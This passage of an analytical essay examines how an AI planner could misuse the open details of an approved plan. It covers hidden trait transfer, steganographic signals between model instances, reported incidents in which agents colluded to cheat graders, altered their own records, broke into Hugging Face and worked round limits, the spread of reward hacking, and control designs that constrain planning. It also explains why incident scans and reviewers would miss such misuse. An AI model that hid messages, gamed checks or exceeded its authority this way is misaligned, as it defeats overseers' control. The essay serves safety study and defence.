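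Rewriting text doesn't remove the trace if the model with the trait does the rewriting. Gisler and colleagues asked animal-loving teacher models to paraphrase 1,000 sentences unrelated to animals, and a second model rejected any paraphrase that changed the meaning. Training student models on the accepted paraphrases raised their preference for dolphins by 19 percentage points and for eagles by 11, though the effect was small for wolves and elephants and not significant for owls. Paraphrases of sentences that insulted dolphins still raised the preference for dolphins by 18 points, so the choice of wording was enough to pass on a preference that the text contradicted. The city therefore couldn't rely on fixing the content of every enquiry and leaving only the phrasing to the planner.

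Mixing in data from another source often helps stop a teacher's traits from passing to a student. In earlier work that Clarke and colleagues describe, taking a quarter of the data from an unbiased teacher nearly eliminated the transfer. Their own experiments show that mixing can also enable it. They told a teacher to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 number lists for a user called Michael. A student trained on these lists alone never answered in German. A new student trained on the same lists plus 100,000 ordinary ones written for other users answered in German 72% of the time when a prompt mentioned Michael, and never otherwise.

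They suggest that training linked German to the number task because the name and the task always occurred together in the first dataset. The ordinary lists showed the same task without German, which left the name as the distinguishing feature. The effect disappeared without names and also when general instructions replaced the ordinary lists, so it depended on both the name and the similarity of the added data.

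The city's data could have the same structure if the planner wrote all the enquiries from one district and another system wrote the rest. A chatbot trained only on the planner's share might behave normally, while one trained on the full set might treat residents of that district differently. The city should therefore test the final chatbot, trained on the full set, with prompts that mention each district.

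A newer method, SALVE, describes the hidden trait in words. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) reports that, when the data was diluted with neutral numbers, SALVE began to name the right animal at about the same dilution at which the student began to prefer it. Such a check could warn an approver about a trait that nobody had thought to look for. A simpler precaution is to test for unwanted traits in the model that writes the chatbot's training data, and to use a model with a different base from the chatbot's to write it.

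### Messages for another instance

Passing on a trait through training is slow and imprecise. To coordinate during a plan, the planner would need to put a particular message into ordinary text that another instance could read without any training. PaperNotes' *Early Signs of Steganographic Capabilities in Frontier LLMs* summarises an evaluation of leading models on two tasks. The first tested this ability directly by asking a model to hide a short phrase in its answer to an ordinary request, so that another instance could recover it but a monitor wouldn't notice it. The second tested whether a model could reason in an encoded form.

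The leading models of 2025 generally failed to hide even short messages from the monitor under ordinary conditions. Some succeeded when the researchers gave them extra help, such as a chance to agree on a code first, and they showed early signs of simple encoded reasoning. Previous studies measured only a few bits or trained small models for the task, so their results can't be combined with these to show a trend across model generations. The models of 2026 are far more capable, so the 2025 failures are a poor guide to what they can do.

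In these tests, the researchers asked for a hidden message, supplied its content and arranged for a reader. A planner acting without such a request would need its own reason to send a message and would have to expect another instance to look for it. A model that can hide messages when asked might never do so unprompted.

To look for the tendency, researchers could give a planner an ordinary task and a private fact that would help another instance, without suggesting that it share the fact. They could then change the fact and see whether the planner's free choices change too. This alone wouldn't show that the planner meant to share the fact, since the owl teacher's numbers also depended on its private instruction. The researchers would also need to vary the audience. In the meter plan, they could tell the planner in half the runs that another instance will read the schedule, and in the other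 half that only residents will. If the order of the districts reveals the fact equally well in both halves, the leak is probably a side effect. If the order reveals the fact only when the planner is told that another instance will read it, the planner is probably choosing the order for that reader.

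## Incidents and experiments with groups of agents

AI agents have already coordinated on a large scale without anyone asking them to. In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents at once to test how well its models could attack software. Each agent was supposed to be isolated from the rest, but about 1,200 of them used an unsanctioned message board to help one another cheat. About 700 of these went on to break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

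In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reconstructed the incident for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. They had about 1,300 records of the agents' actions and private reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged in about five days.

### Why the agents attacked Hugging Face

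Each agent had a task from a test called ExploitGym, which required it to retrieve a piece of secret data by using one particular flaw in a program. According to its instructions, any other method would fail. The test's designers estimate that 30% to 40% of the programs can't be exploited in this way. Agents that concluded their task was impossible looked for ways to cheat and found one another in the process.

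Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the right answer to any task without exploiting anything, which would have earned full marks. But they had read the paper describing the test, and they wrongly believed that a grader would check how they had obtained the answer. They spent the following days trying to learn how the grading worked and to make their cheating look legitimate, partly by altering the records of their actions. This led to the attack, because the agents hoped that Hugging Face held records of earlier runs or details of the grader.

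Wijk and colleagues had an AI system classify the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several motives. The system found that 97 wanted information about the grader or access to it, 89 wanted solutions or records of other runs, and 21 mentioned helping their peers or the group. When it picked one main motive for each agent, it chose understanding the grader for about 60% and finding solutions or records for about 30%. The investigators didn't have time to check these classifications in detail.

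Many agents knew they had gone outside their task. One reasoned that "the user only authorizes target server", which excluded Hugging Face. Another called the attack malicious and stayed out of it. But of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90% joined in. Greenblatt (2026), in a short summary of the investigation, adds that the agents were trying to fool an automated grader and rarely seemed to want to deceive people.

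### How well they coordinated

Each agent was trying to get a high score on its own task, but the agents still helped one another. Some volunteered for experiments that would probably make them fail but would teach the others something about the grader. One of them reasoned, "We should obey collective." Many volunteers had little to lose, because they believed that their own score was already lost. One agent proposed such an experiment but cancelled its own attempt at it minutes before submitting its work, because the experiment might have made it fail.

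Training may explain some of this helpfulness. A researcher told the investigators that the agents had learned in training to collaborate in certain cases. About 95% of the participants were instances of one internal research model. OpenAI writes in its technical report that this model was trained while agents were already leaving one another messages. If those messages helped agents score well, training could have strengthened the habit.

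The incident is also relevant to the theory of focal points. Agents often understood very terse messages at once, which the investigators suggest may be because they were instances of the same or similar models doing similar tasks. Conventions still took effort to establish. On 9 July an agent set up a personal mailbox, but no other agent ever wrote to it. About five hours later a second agent had the same idea, apparently independently, and others copied its version. Agents also overwrote one another's work and sometimes posted under the wrong name, until a few began to sign their messages cryptographically. They could repair these misunderstandings because they could talk. Two instances that communicate only through permitted choices, like the meter planner and the inspection rota, could not ask what a signal meant.

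The agent that stayed out of the attack did not stop it, although Drexler argues that one defector can be enough to stop a collusive scheme. Orders from a few coordinators also spread widely. One agent sent about a tenth of all assignments while it was active, and nine of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work that traced back to it. A planner with its own goal might therefore need to persuade only a few other instances, if they pass the work on.

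The investigators had too much material to read themselves, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind the other 5% of the participants. It often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reviewing, and the investigators could not rule out that it had misled them. This shows the difficulty of using copies as evaluators when investigating copies that worked together.

### Anthropic's review of its own models

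Anthropic described smaller incidents in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). The company sorted Claude's actions into four kinds:

- running commands on a server by exploiting a basic software flaw
- submitting a sensitive form on a real website
- reaching data that required a token or a fee
- getting round limits on its own tool for fetching web pages

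Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged that the cases had minimal real-world impact and were much less severe than its earlier cybersecurity incidents.

According to PyTorchKR's Korean summary of the review (2026), in most of the reported cases Claude couldn't finish the task as given and worked round a restriction instead of stopping, a pattern Anthropic calls persistence. The UK's AI Security Institute tested Claude Mythos 5 in a more extreme setting, with internet access and without its usual cyber safeguards. The model took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

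One action in the October review shows how a loosely worded task can go wrong. Anthropic had asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carry them out. On a page about an unsolved homicide, the model submitted a made-up tip through a police form about someone it claimed to have seen nearby. Its instructions forbade it to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive. But Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying the instructions "did not rule out form submissions". The police system marked the tip as spam, and nobody investigated it.

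Anthropic responded by turning off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. It also thinks that stating the target, the permitted actions and the network boundary more clearly might have prevented some of the failures. But real users give Claude ambiguous tasks every day, so the company also relies on alignment training and on classifiers that flag bad behaviour. Likewise, when the city rewrites the supplier step, it can fix only the gaps it has noticed.

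### Cheating that spreads through shared work

Unlike incidents, experiments can show what caused an agent to join in. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents, about 80% of them instances of one OpenAI model. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test, which every correct solution would fail. The instructions forbade agents to tailor their code to the tests and told them to stop and explain if they couldn't finish. An agent counted as cheating if it made its code pass the faulty test anyway.

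When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, each agent could read the code its teammates had submitted in the previous round, with each piece labeled as accepted or rejected. Among agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

Vaid then varied one feature of the record or the instructions at a time. A sentence stating that code counts as accepted if it passes the visible tests had a large effect, even when agents had no cheat to copy. Single agents that read this sentence cheated in 30 of 68 cases, compared with 4 of 68 for team members that had an empty record and no such sentence. Both groups had the same rule against cheating. Telling a planner how its results will be judged may therefore weaken the approver's own rules about how to get them.

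Rejecting a cheat didn't stop others from copying it. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that saw the cheat in the record cheated too. Vaid suggests that agents treat an "accepted" label as permission and also learn a working method from the record. Warnings from an honest teammate helped more. When an unlabelled record contained one cheater, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 after one warning and two after two warnings. But when the record marked the cheat as accepted, 82% still cheated after a warning.

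The largest experiment placed agents in networks of 256, where each saw the code of six neighbours, without labels. One planted agent cheated in every round. Among agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. The experiments with labels give stronger evidence that cheating neighbours cause cheating, because here Vaid controlled only the planted agents, and most of the cheating neighbours had chosen to cheat. The spread also depended on the problem, as none of the 3,055 agents cheated on a second one.

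In the networks without warnings, the agents influenced one another only through work they were supposed to share. The rota instance would also read the planner's schedule as shared work, so a visible choice in it may be able to change that instance's conduct without any private message. But the cheats openly demonstrated a method, and copying it directly helped the agent that did so. A signal in a schedule would have to influence the rota instance without demonstrating a method or directly helping it.

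Models differed greatly. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and when it could see a cheat that had been accepted, it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. Vaid notes that another study found more copying in an earlier Claude model than in an OpenAI model, so the ranking may depend on the setting.

### Which behaviours stayed within the approved task

Most of these agents' actions broke a limit, so they don't count as strict adversarial refinement, which satisfies every approved step.

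| Behaviour | Within the approved task? |
|---|---|
| Breaking into Hugging Face | No, as many agents recognised |
| Exchanging messages in July | No, because OpenAI meant the agents to work in isolation |
| Leaving notes for other agents in May | OpenAI had granted the access, but for another purpose |
| Working round limits on data or tools | No |
| Sending the police a false tip | Arguably, on a literal reading |
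| Tailoring code to a faulty test | No, the instructions forbade it |

The notes in May come closest to signalling through permitted choices. An agent in training needed a file it couldn't reach, so it left a note asking other agents for it, and others began leaving notes too. According to OpenAI, the agents used access it had given them for ordinary work and exploited no vulnerability. A planner that publishes a schedule partly to signal to a second reader would also be using a legitimate channel for its own purpose. But the notes were in plain words, and the agents wrote them to help with the tasks OpenAI had set.

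The false tip is a refinement that the approver would have rejected. The stricter test from the first section would have caught it, because the possible results of "carry out an example task on this page" included a false report to the police. Nothing in the published account suggests that Claude wanted to mislead anyone. It had to invent a task and complete it, and it used bad judgement, so this looks like incompetence rather than a hidden goal.

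In none of these cases did an agent comply fully while hiding a goal from its approver. But the cases weaken one objection to the idea of adversarial refinement, that separate instances would not be inclined to work together or to pursue an unapproved aim. The July agents did both, though their aim was a high score on the test they had been given. A planner that wants to influence next spring's vote would need a goal that extends beyond its task.

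It is also unclear what these agents would have done if they had been unable to break the rules. According to the nearest unblocked strategy argument, they would have turned to whatever the rules still allowed. Incidents of this kind can't test that prediction, because agents that get past a limit have no need to look for a permitted alternative.

### Why the strict form would rarely be reported

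Companies mostly find incidents by searching for broken limits. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a scan of about 481 million transcripts. The first stage looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, which Claude then reviewed. The scan found the four serious incidents that Anthropic already knew about and no others of that severity. A meter schedule that favours certain districts contains no such sign of internet access, so the first stage would probably discard it. A newer Anthropic classifier, described in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, would also miss the schedule, because it looks for models that try to escape a test environment or unexpectedly gain internet access.

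Outsiders can also report an agent's break-in. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, three days before OpenAI detected suspicious activity on its own systems. A supplier that loses a contract to another qualified firm has much less reason to complain than the victim of a break-in.

People can overlook even open coordination. In late May, an OpenAI team noticed an agent using a message board. On 27 June, staff investigating an alert found that agents had improvised a message board, and the on-call responders advised that the test didn't need to stop. OpenAI writes that the leaders responsible for incidents didn't yet grasp how significant the messages were. Plain messages between agents attracted little concern, so an unusual order of districts would probably attract none.

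Intent is also hard to prove. Wijk and colleagues could establish the agents' motives because the agents, like the councillors in Westminster, had written down their reasoning. A planner that makes a permitted choice can usually give an ordinary reason for it, and a reviewer who finds that reason plausible has nothing to report.

The company involved also influences what outsiders learn. OpenAI set the dates for the METR investigation and could remove non-public information from the published version. The investigation did not cover whether the behaviour was part of a broader pattern. The Decoder reported that, shortly before the investigation, METR had urged companies to log incidents systematically and investigate the motives behind the most serious ones. Such a log would help when an agent breaks a limit, but a plan that complies with its limits would be logged only if someone suspected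 it.

A simple calculation shows how little the absence of reports reveals. Suppose someone thinks there is a 20% chance that a planner somewhere has misused its free choices in this way, and that such a case would come to light and reach the public with probability *d*. If no report appears, the chance should fall to

0.2(1 − *d*) / (0.2(1 − *d*) + 0.8).

The chance falls to 2.4% with *d* = 0.9, which might suit a break-in at another company, but only to 19.2% with *d* = 0.05. A lack of reports can't raise the estimate above 20%, so it would be a mistake to treat it as a sign of skilful concealment.

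The lack of reported cases is stronger evidence against frequent misuse than against rare misuse. If the misuse had happened a thousand times and each case had an independent 1% chance of being reported, the probability of no reports would be 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about one in 23,000. But the cases wouldn't be independent if they all went unnoticed because nobody had looked.

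## Proposed designs that constrain how plans are filled in

If people would rarely detect misuse of the choices a plan leaves open, an approver has reason to limit it in advance. The best-known designs for doing so focus more on how people choose a plan or prove it safe than on who settles the open details.

### Drexler's open agency model

Drexler's *The Open Agency Model* proposes dividing a large task among separate roles, in contrast to a single agent that forms its plans privately and then acts on them. People give a goal to several generative models, which write many different plans. Independent critics compare the plans, and people choose one with help from AI advisers. Specialised agents then carry out the chosen plan in small steps, each with a schedule and a budget, while other systems monitor the results so that people can revise the plan. Drexler intends this for tasks such as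 building a factory or developing a drug, which need several skills over a long period.

The planner in the water-meter plan both writes the outline and fills it in. Drexler's model splits these jobs, which spreads the free choices over several stages.

| Stage | Who settles the details | Who sees them |
|---|---|---|
| Proposing | The models that write the plans | Critics and people see the finished proposals |
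| Choosing | People, but only by picking among proposals | The people and their AI advisers |
| Carrying out | Agents with limited tasks | Monitoring systems, which report to people |
| Revising | People, using newly written proposals | Critics and advisers again |

At the first stage, Drexler accepts that models may exchange messages nobody else can interpret while they develop a proposal, because ordinary language is too limited for design work. He wants the proposal itself to be clear, and he wants evaluators to favour plans whose explanations stand up to scrutiny. This helps against a planner that hides what its plan will do, but less against one that puts the evenly divided districts first and explains, accurately, that their pipes are old.

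A commenter on Drexler's essay questioned how much people decide by choosing among proposals. A proposal for an advanced task contains at least kilobytes of information, and reviewers could hardly read more than about four billion proposals. Picking one of four billion conveys 32 bits, or four bytes, so the models that wrote the proposal have decided nearly all the rest. A city that compares eight proposals contributes only three bits, while the choice of supplier and the order of the districts involve about 19. Three bits may still be enough to avoid a harmful plan, since most details don't matter to the city. The commenter would rather have reviewers pick the better of two drafts repeatedly as the plan is developed, with each comparison adding at most one bit.

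Another commenter suggested quietly asking 10 or 20 other models the same question and checking that none proposes a significantly different plan. This works where competent planners should reach the same answer. But two honest planners that picked at random from the meter plan's 645,120 refinements would almost never agree, so a difference in those details would not be suspicious.

The third stage limits the planner more, because another system makes the remaining choices. *Role Architectures*, Drexler's follow-up essay, recommends that a model perform each task as a separate trial, with no memory of earlier ones. An agent that decides the order of the districts would then know about households in arrears only if its instructions mentioned them. However, the planner may write those instructions, and it can leave the agent fewer choices by making the plan more detailed. For example, the plan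 could name the supplier, so that the agent only signs the contract.

The overseers in *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* check things like budgets, milestones and compliance with regulations. A meter schedule could pass all these checks and still favour the divided districts or carry a message.

### Dalrymple's architecture and the gatekeeper

Dalrymple took the name and many of the high-level ideas of his open agency architecture from Drexler, but he wanted mathematical proof that a plan is safe. *Davidad's Bold Plan for Alignment*, an explanation by Kolly and Segerie that Dalrymple proofread, describes how it would work. AI systems close to human level would help people build a formal model of the world, and people would check it line by line. Other systems would help people state in the same formal language what must not happen. Developers would then train a policy, a rule for choosing actions,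 inside the model and try to prove that it meets those requirements. After further tests, the policy would run in the real world for a limited time, such as a week, and would train narrower agents for tasks lasting perhaps a minute.

The architecture became Safeguarded AI, a programme of the British research funding agency ARIA. Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, calls the resulting safeguard a *gatekeeper*. It has three main ingredients:

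- a mathematical model of the system and its surroundings
- a specification, which states what the system may do to those surroundings
- a *proof certificate*, a record from which a simple program can check that the policy meets the specification

A typical specification puts an upper limit on the probability that the AI system injures someone who would have been unharmed if it had done nothing. The proof covers statements of this kind: whenever condition A holds at time *t*₀,

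P(B holds at time *t*₁) ≤ ε,

where B is the harm and ε is the largest acceptable probability. A powerful AI system can search for the proof without anyone having to trust it, because the checker rejects an invalid one. If verification of the main policy fails while it is running, a more cautious backup policy takes over.

This comes close to the stricter test for plans, because the method checks the worst possible outcome wherever the model leaves something open without giving it a probability. The proof also applies to a particular trained policy, so it covers what that policy will do whatever its motives, which an approved outline does not.

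### What remains open after the proof

Kolly and Segerie report Dalrymple's analogy for why a specification need not contain all human values. A person who knows little about music can still protect their hearing by keeping the sound below 80 decibels. That limit prevents hearing damage but doesn't constrain which music is played.

The programme's specifications would also leave details of a plan open. In *A list of core AI safety problems and how I hope to solve them*, Dalrymple proposes to specify the absence of a catastrophe and perhaps a few limited tasks, such as supplying clean water. A policy that supplies clean water and also nudges a local vote would satisfy that specification. If many policies satisfy it, the proof doesn't determine which one training will produce. The architecture includes a procedure that chooses among policies based on how much each stakeholder would gain, but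 the procedure can weigh only the effects that the model represents.

The model must therefore predict the effects that matter. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, a 2024 paper by Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues, sets out the general approach. One objection raised in a discussion of the paper is that the model may need to be nearly as intelligent as the AI system it is meant to check. To approve computer code, for instance, the model would have to tell safe code from code with an undiscovered flaw. To rule out steering in the meter plan, it would have to predict how the order of the districts affects the vote. Time limits leave another gap, because a proof that covers only the week in which the policy runs doesn't cover a vote next spring or a ten-year supply contract.

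The planner also chooses the details of the certificate. Dalrymple wants to give AI systems as much freedom as possible in how they argue for a safety limit, so the same fact may have many valid proofs. A planner could use its choice of proof to signal to another instance that reads the certificate. The city can prevent this fairly easily by letting only the checker see the certificate and publishing only whether it passed.

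### The request for a small example

A commenter on Dalrymple's original post asked for a small example in which only mild policies satisfy the theorem. A mild policy does its task without changing much else, so such an example would directly answer the worry about steering.

No published example seems to meet the request. One of the two writers of the 2023 explanation later said their main concern about the project was its "complete lack" of prototypes. They had hoped for a toy version based on the video game Super Mario, but none had appeared after two years. Someone who had studied the underlying mathematics replied that they couldn't tell what such a version would be. A later reply pointed out that an ARIA funding call mentions a gatekeeper in a video game, but this is only a request for an example. In a separate discussion of *A list of core AI safety problems and how I hope to solve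 them*, Dalrymple cited an existing paper that combines training by reward with formal checking. That paper addresses whether anyone can prove things about a trained policy, not whether only mild policies would pass. He also doubted that existing checking methods would scale well.

It is easy to construct a small example once someone has said what should stay unchanged. Suppose the crews will finish four of the eight districts before the vote, and voters in four of the eight are evenly divided. The specification requires all eight districts to get meters in the end, with exactly two of the divided ones among the first four. There are 70 ways to choose which four districts go first, and 36 of them include exactly two divided ones. Counting the orders within each half,

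36 × 24 × 24 = 20,736

of the 40,320 schedules pass. All of them are mild in the sense that they give the divided districts no head start. But a choice among 20,736 schedules can still carry 14.3 bits, compared with 15.3 before, so the rule stops this kind of steering and leaves signals almost untouched.

The example works because someone thought of the vote. A general theorem would have to define mildness without a list of everything the policy should leave alone. One idea is to penalise a policy for each fact it makes certain beyond what the specification requires. A comment on *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* calls this "a two-edged sword", because the specification omits many things that people want to be true. For example, the city would like its crews to avoid the flooded district in March even if nobody wrote that down, but the penalty would discourage a helpful planner from ensuring this.

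### The programme changes direction

ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (28 November 2025) announced that the programme would no longer fund a team to develop specialised AI systems for the gatekeeper. Dalrymple said in the interview that leading models had improved faster than he had predicted, so he expected many of the abilities he needed to exist soon anyway. He had already thought it more likely than not that no applicant would succeed. The programme would instead broaden its mathematical toolkit to cover software, hardware and groups of AI agents whose work people can audit. He suggested a formally verified firewall as a first demonstration, partly to protect power grids and water systems that now communicate over the internet.

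Nora Ammann was directing the programme by the time its revised thesis appeared in May 2026. In *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann explains that £18 million meant for training models had moved to the toolkit. Timely international agreement to use gatekeepers had also come to seem less likely, so the programme now aims to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. Its possible applications include water and wastewater operations.

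Cybersecurity suits the method because software can have an exact specification. Ammann cites an earlier American programme whose verified components withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, including a crewed helicopter. Such results don't carry over to a step like "write the notices", because nobody has an exact specification for it.

The revised thesis notes that as AI systems do more of the proving, trust comes to depend on the specifications and assumptions, which people must audit. The toolkit is therefore meant to show people hidden assumptions and counterexamples, and to let them trace where particular choices came from. However, AI systems will also help write the specifications. A misaligned planner could leave the vote out of a specification it helped draft, and every later proof would still be valid. The NSA was in a similar position when it supplied the constants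 for a standard that others then implemented correctly.

### Intent compilation

*Toward a Science of Intent* (Armesto and Kolb, 2026) proposes *intent compilation*, a method for office tasks that works without complete formal proof. It turns a partly specified request into written rules that people can inspect and that limit what an AI agent may do. The rules form four contracts, which cover the meaning of the task, the evidence the agent may use, the method it must follow and the authority it has.

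In their example, someone asks an agent to rebook a trip because a meeting has moved. The contracts identify the traveller and the new meeting time, require flight data less than 15 minutes old, and set out the steps for checking company policy. The agent may hold a domestic fare in the same cabin if the extra cost stays under a cap, but it must ask before changing an international trip.

The *delegation envelope* is the set of actions that satisfy all four contracts, so the agent can take them without asking. The agent may be unsure whether an action qualifies, so Armesto and Kolb also define a probabilistic version, which includes an action if the probability that it meets all four contracts reaches a threshold. The threshold rises with the severity of the action. If an agent is 99% sure that an action meets each contract, and the four judgements are independent, the joint probability is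 0.99⁴, or about 96%. That might be enough for moving a crew by a day but too low for signing a ten-year supply agreement, which the agent would have to refer to the city.

A *closure gap* measures how much of a contract remains unsettled. For contract *i*,

C*ᵢ* = 1 − P(contract *i* is specified well enough for this kind of action).

If the city hasn't said who may sign the supply contract, the gap in authority is large, and the agent should ask instead of thinking longer about suppliers.

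A plan with a small closure gap can still leave many free choices. "Visit the eight districts in any order" is clear about what it permits, so its closure gap can be zero even though its envelope contains 40,320 orders. Adversarial refinement takes place inside the envelope by definition, and the paper's list of failures doesn't include permitted actions that an agent chose for its own purposes. Armesto and Kolb also expect the size of the envelope to help predict successful deployment, because a larger one allows an agent to do more alone. For an approver who distrusts the planner, a larger envelope also means more room for misuse.

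Their treatment of sequences is more useful here. They point out that an institution may permit each step separately but prohibit the combination. For example, an employee may be allowed to draft and approve payments, but not to do both for the same payment. They therefore add a condition on the whole sequence of actions, which can cover, for example, separation of duties and cumulative risk. The city could write such a condition for the schedule and the inspection rota together, so that neither office has to notice the pattern on its own.

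The paper presents a framework and a plan for testing it but contains no new experiments. Both authors are executives at Taller Technologies, which develops two of the systems they cite as examples. The framework's main benefit, that gaps in an instruction become visible before an agent acts, is plausible but untested.

### Four responses to the water-meter plan

These designs limit free choices in four general ways, which the city can also use without the formal machinery. The table compares how each way affects the planner in the meter plan.

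| Response | Signals | Coordination | Steering | Main cost | What the planner still controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specify more | Reduces them slightly | Prevents the combinations that the rules forbid | Prevents the kinds that the rules cover | Drafting time and less use of the planner's knowledge | Everything the rules don't mention |
| Have another party choose | Removes the planner's signals from those choices | Weakens it, unless the other party is a copy | Prevents it if the other party is impartial | A second party must learn the job | The outline and any advice it gives |
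| Choose at random | Removes them from the final choice | Removes the final choice as a means of coordinating | Prevents it among the listed options | An average option instead of the best | The list, if the planner writes it |
| Approve at each level | Rarely catches them | Helps if one approver sees both agents' choices | Catches obvious cases | Reviewers' time | Which options to submit, and the reasons given |

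**Specifying more** works best when the city knows what it wants to prevent. The rule about the divided districts removes one way of influencing the vote. To reduce the schedule's capacity to a single bit with such rules, the city would have to rule out all but two of the 40,320 orders, which would mean doing almost all the scheduling itself. Extra rules can also prevent coordination even when signals still get through. If the city fixes the inspection rota before the planner publishes its schedule, the second instance may still understand a message but can't act on it through the rota.

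**Having another party choose** transfers the free choices to that party. If the city's engineers decide the order of the districts, they could exploit it instead of the planner. The change helps only to the extent that the engineers are more trustworthy than the planner or know fewer secrets. A model from another developer would be a safer choice than a copy of the planner, but it may not know about the flooding in March, and if it asks the planner for advice, the planner regains some influence. The planner also still writes the outline, so it could propose a technical standard that only three suppliers meet. Even an impartial buyer would then be choosing among firms that the planner had in effect selected.

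**Choosing at random**, with the city running the draw, sacrifices little quality when the acceptable options are about equally good, as the ten suppliers that lead to state A may be. The crews' routes differ more in quality, so a quantilizer would reduce the loss there.

The city might ask the planner for a hundred good schedules and draw one at random. This keeps the planner from picking the final schedule, but if outsiders can read the list, the planner can use it to send them a much longer message. There are about 2¹⁰⁰⁵ ways to pick 100 schedules from 40,320, so the list could carry about 1,005 bits, compared with 15.3 for a single schedule. The planner could also put the divided districts early in all hundred schedules. The city should keep the list private and check it for patterns, or have someone else write it.

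**Approving at each level** lets the city see details before they take effect. The planner submits the outline first, then the supplier, then the schedule. Reviewers can reject a supplier that would lock the city in, which they couldn't have done from the outline alone. But the number of items to approve grows quickly. If each of the four steps divides into five smaller ones, and each of those into five more, the city has 4 + 20 + 100 = 124 items. At ten minutes each, reviewing them takes about 21 hours. The city could save time by reviewing only choices that are hard to reverse, such as signing the contract.

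More reviews don't help much if each item looks reasonable, as most of the opposing data analyses did to their reviewers. The planner also learns from every rejection what the reviewers object to, which helps it find a similar option that they will accept. Reviewers have a better chance of noticing steering if they compare a choice with what other planners would do, as the m-value does.

Different steps need different responses. The city could require open servicing and data protection, then choose by lot among the ten suppliers that qualify. Its engineers could decide the order of the districts using the planner's list of seasonal hazards, and one official could review the schedule and the inspection rota together. The planner would still word the notices and the monthly reports.
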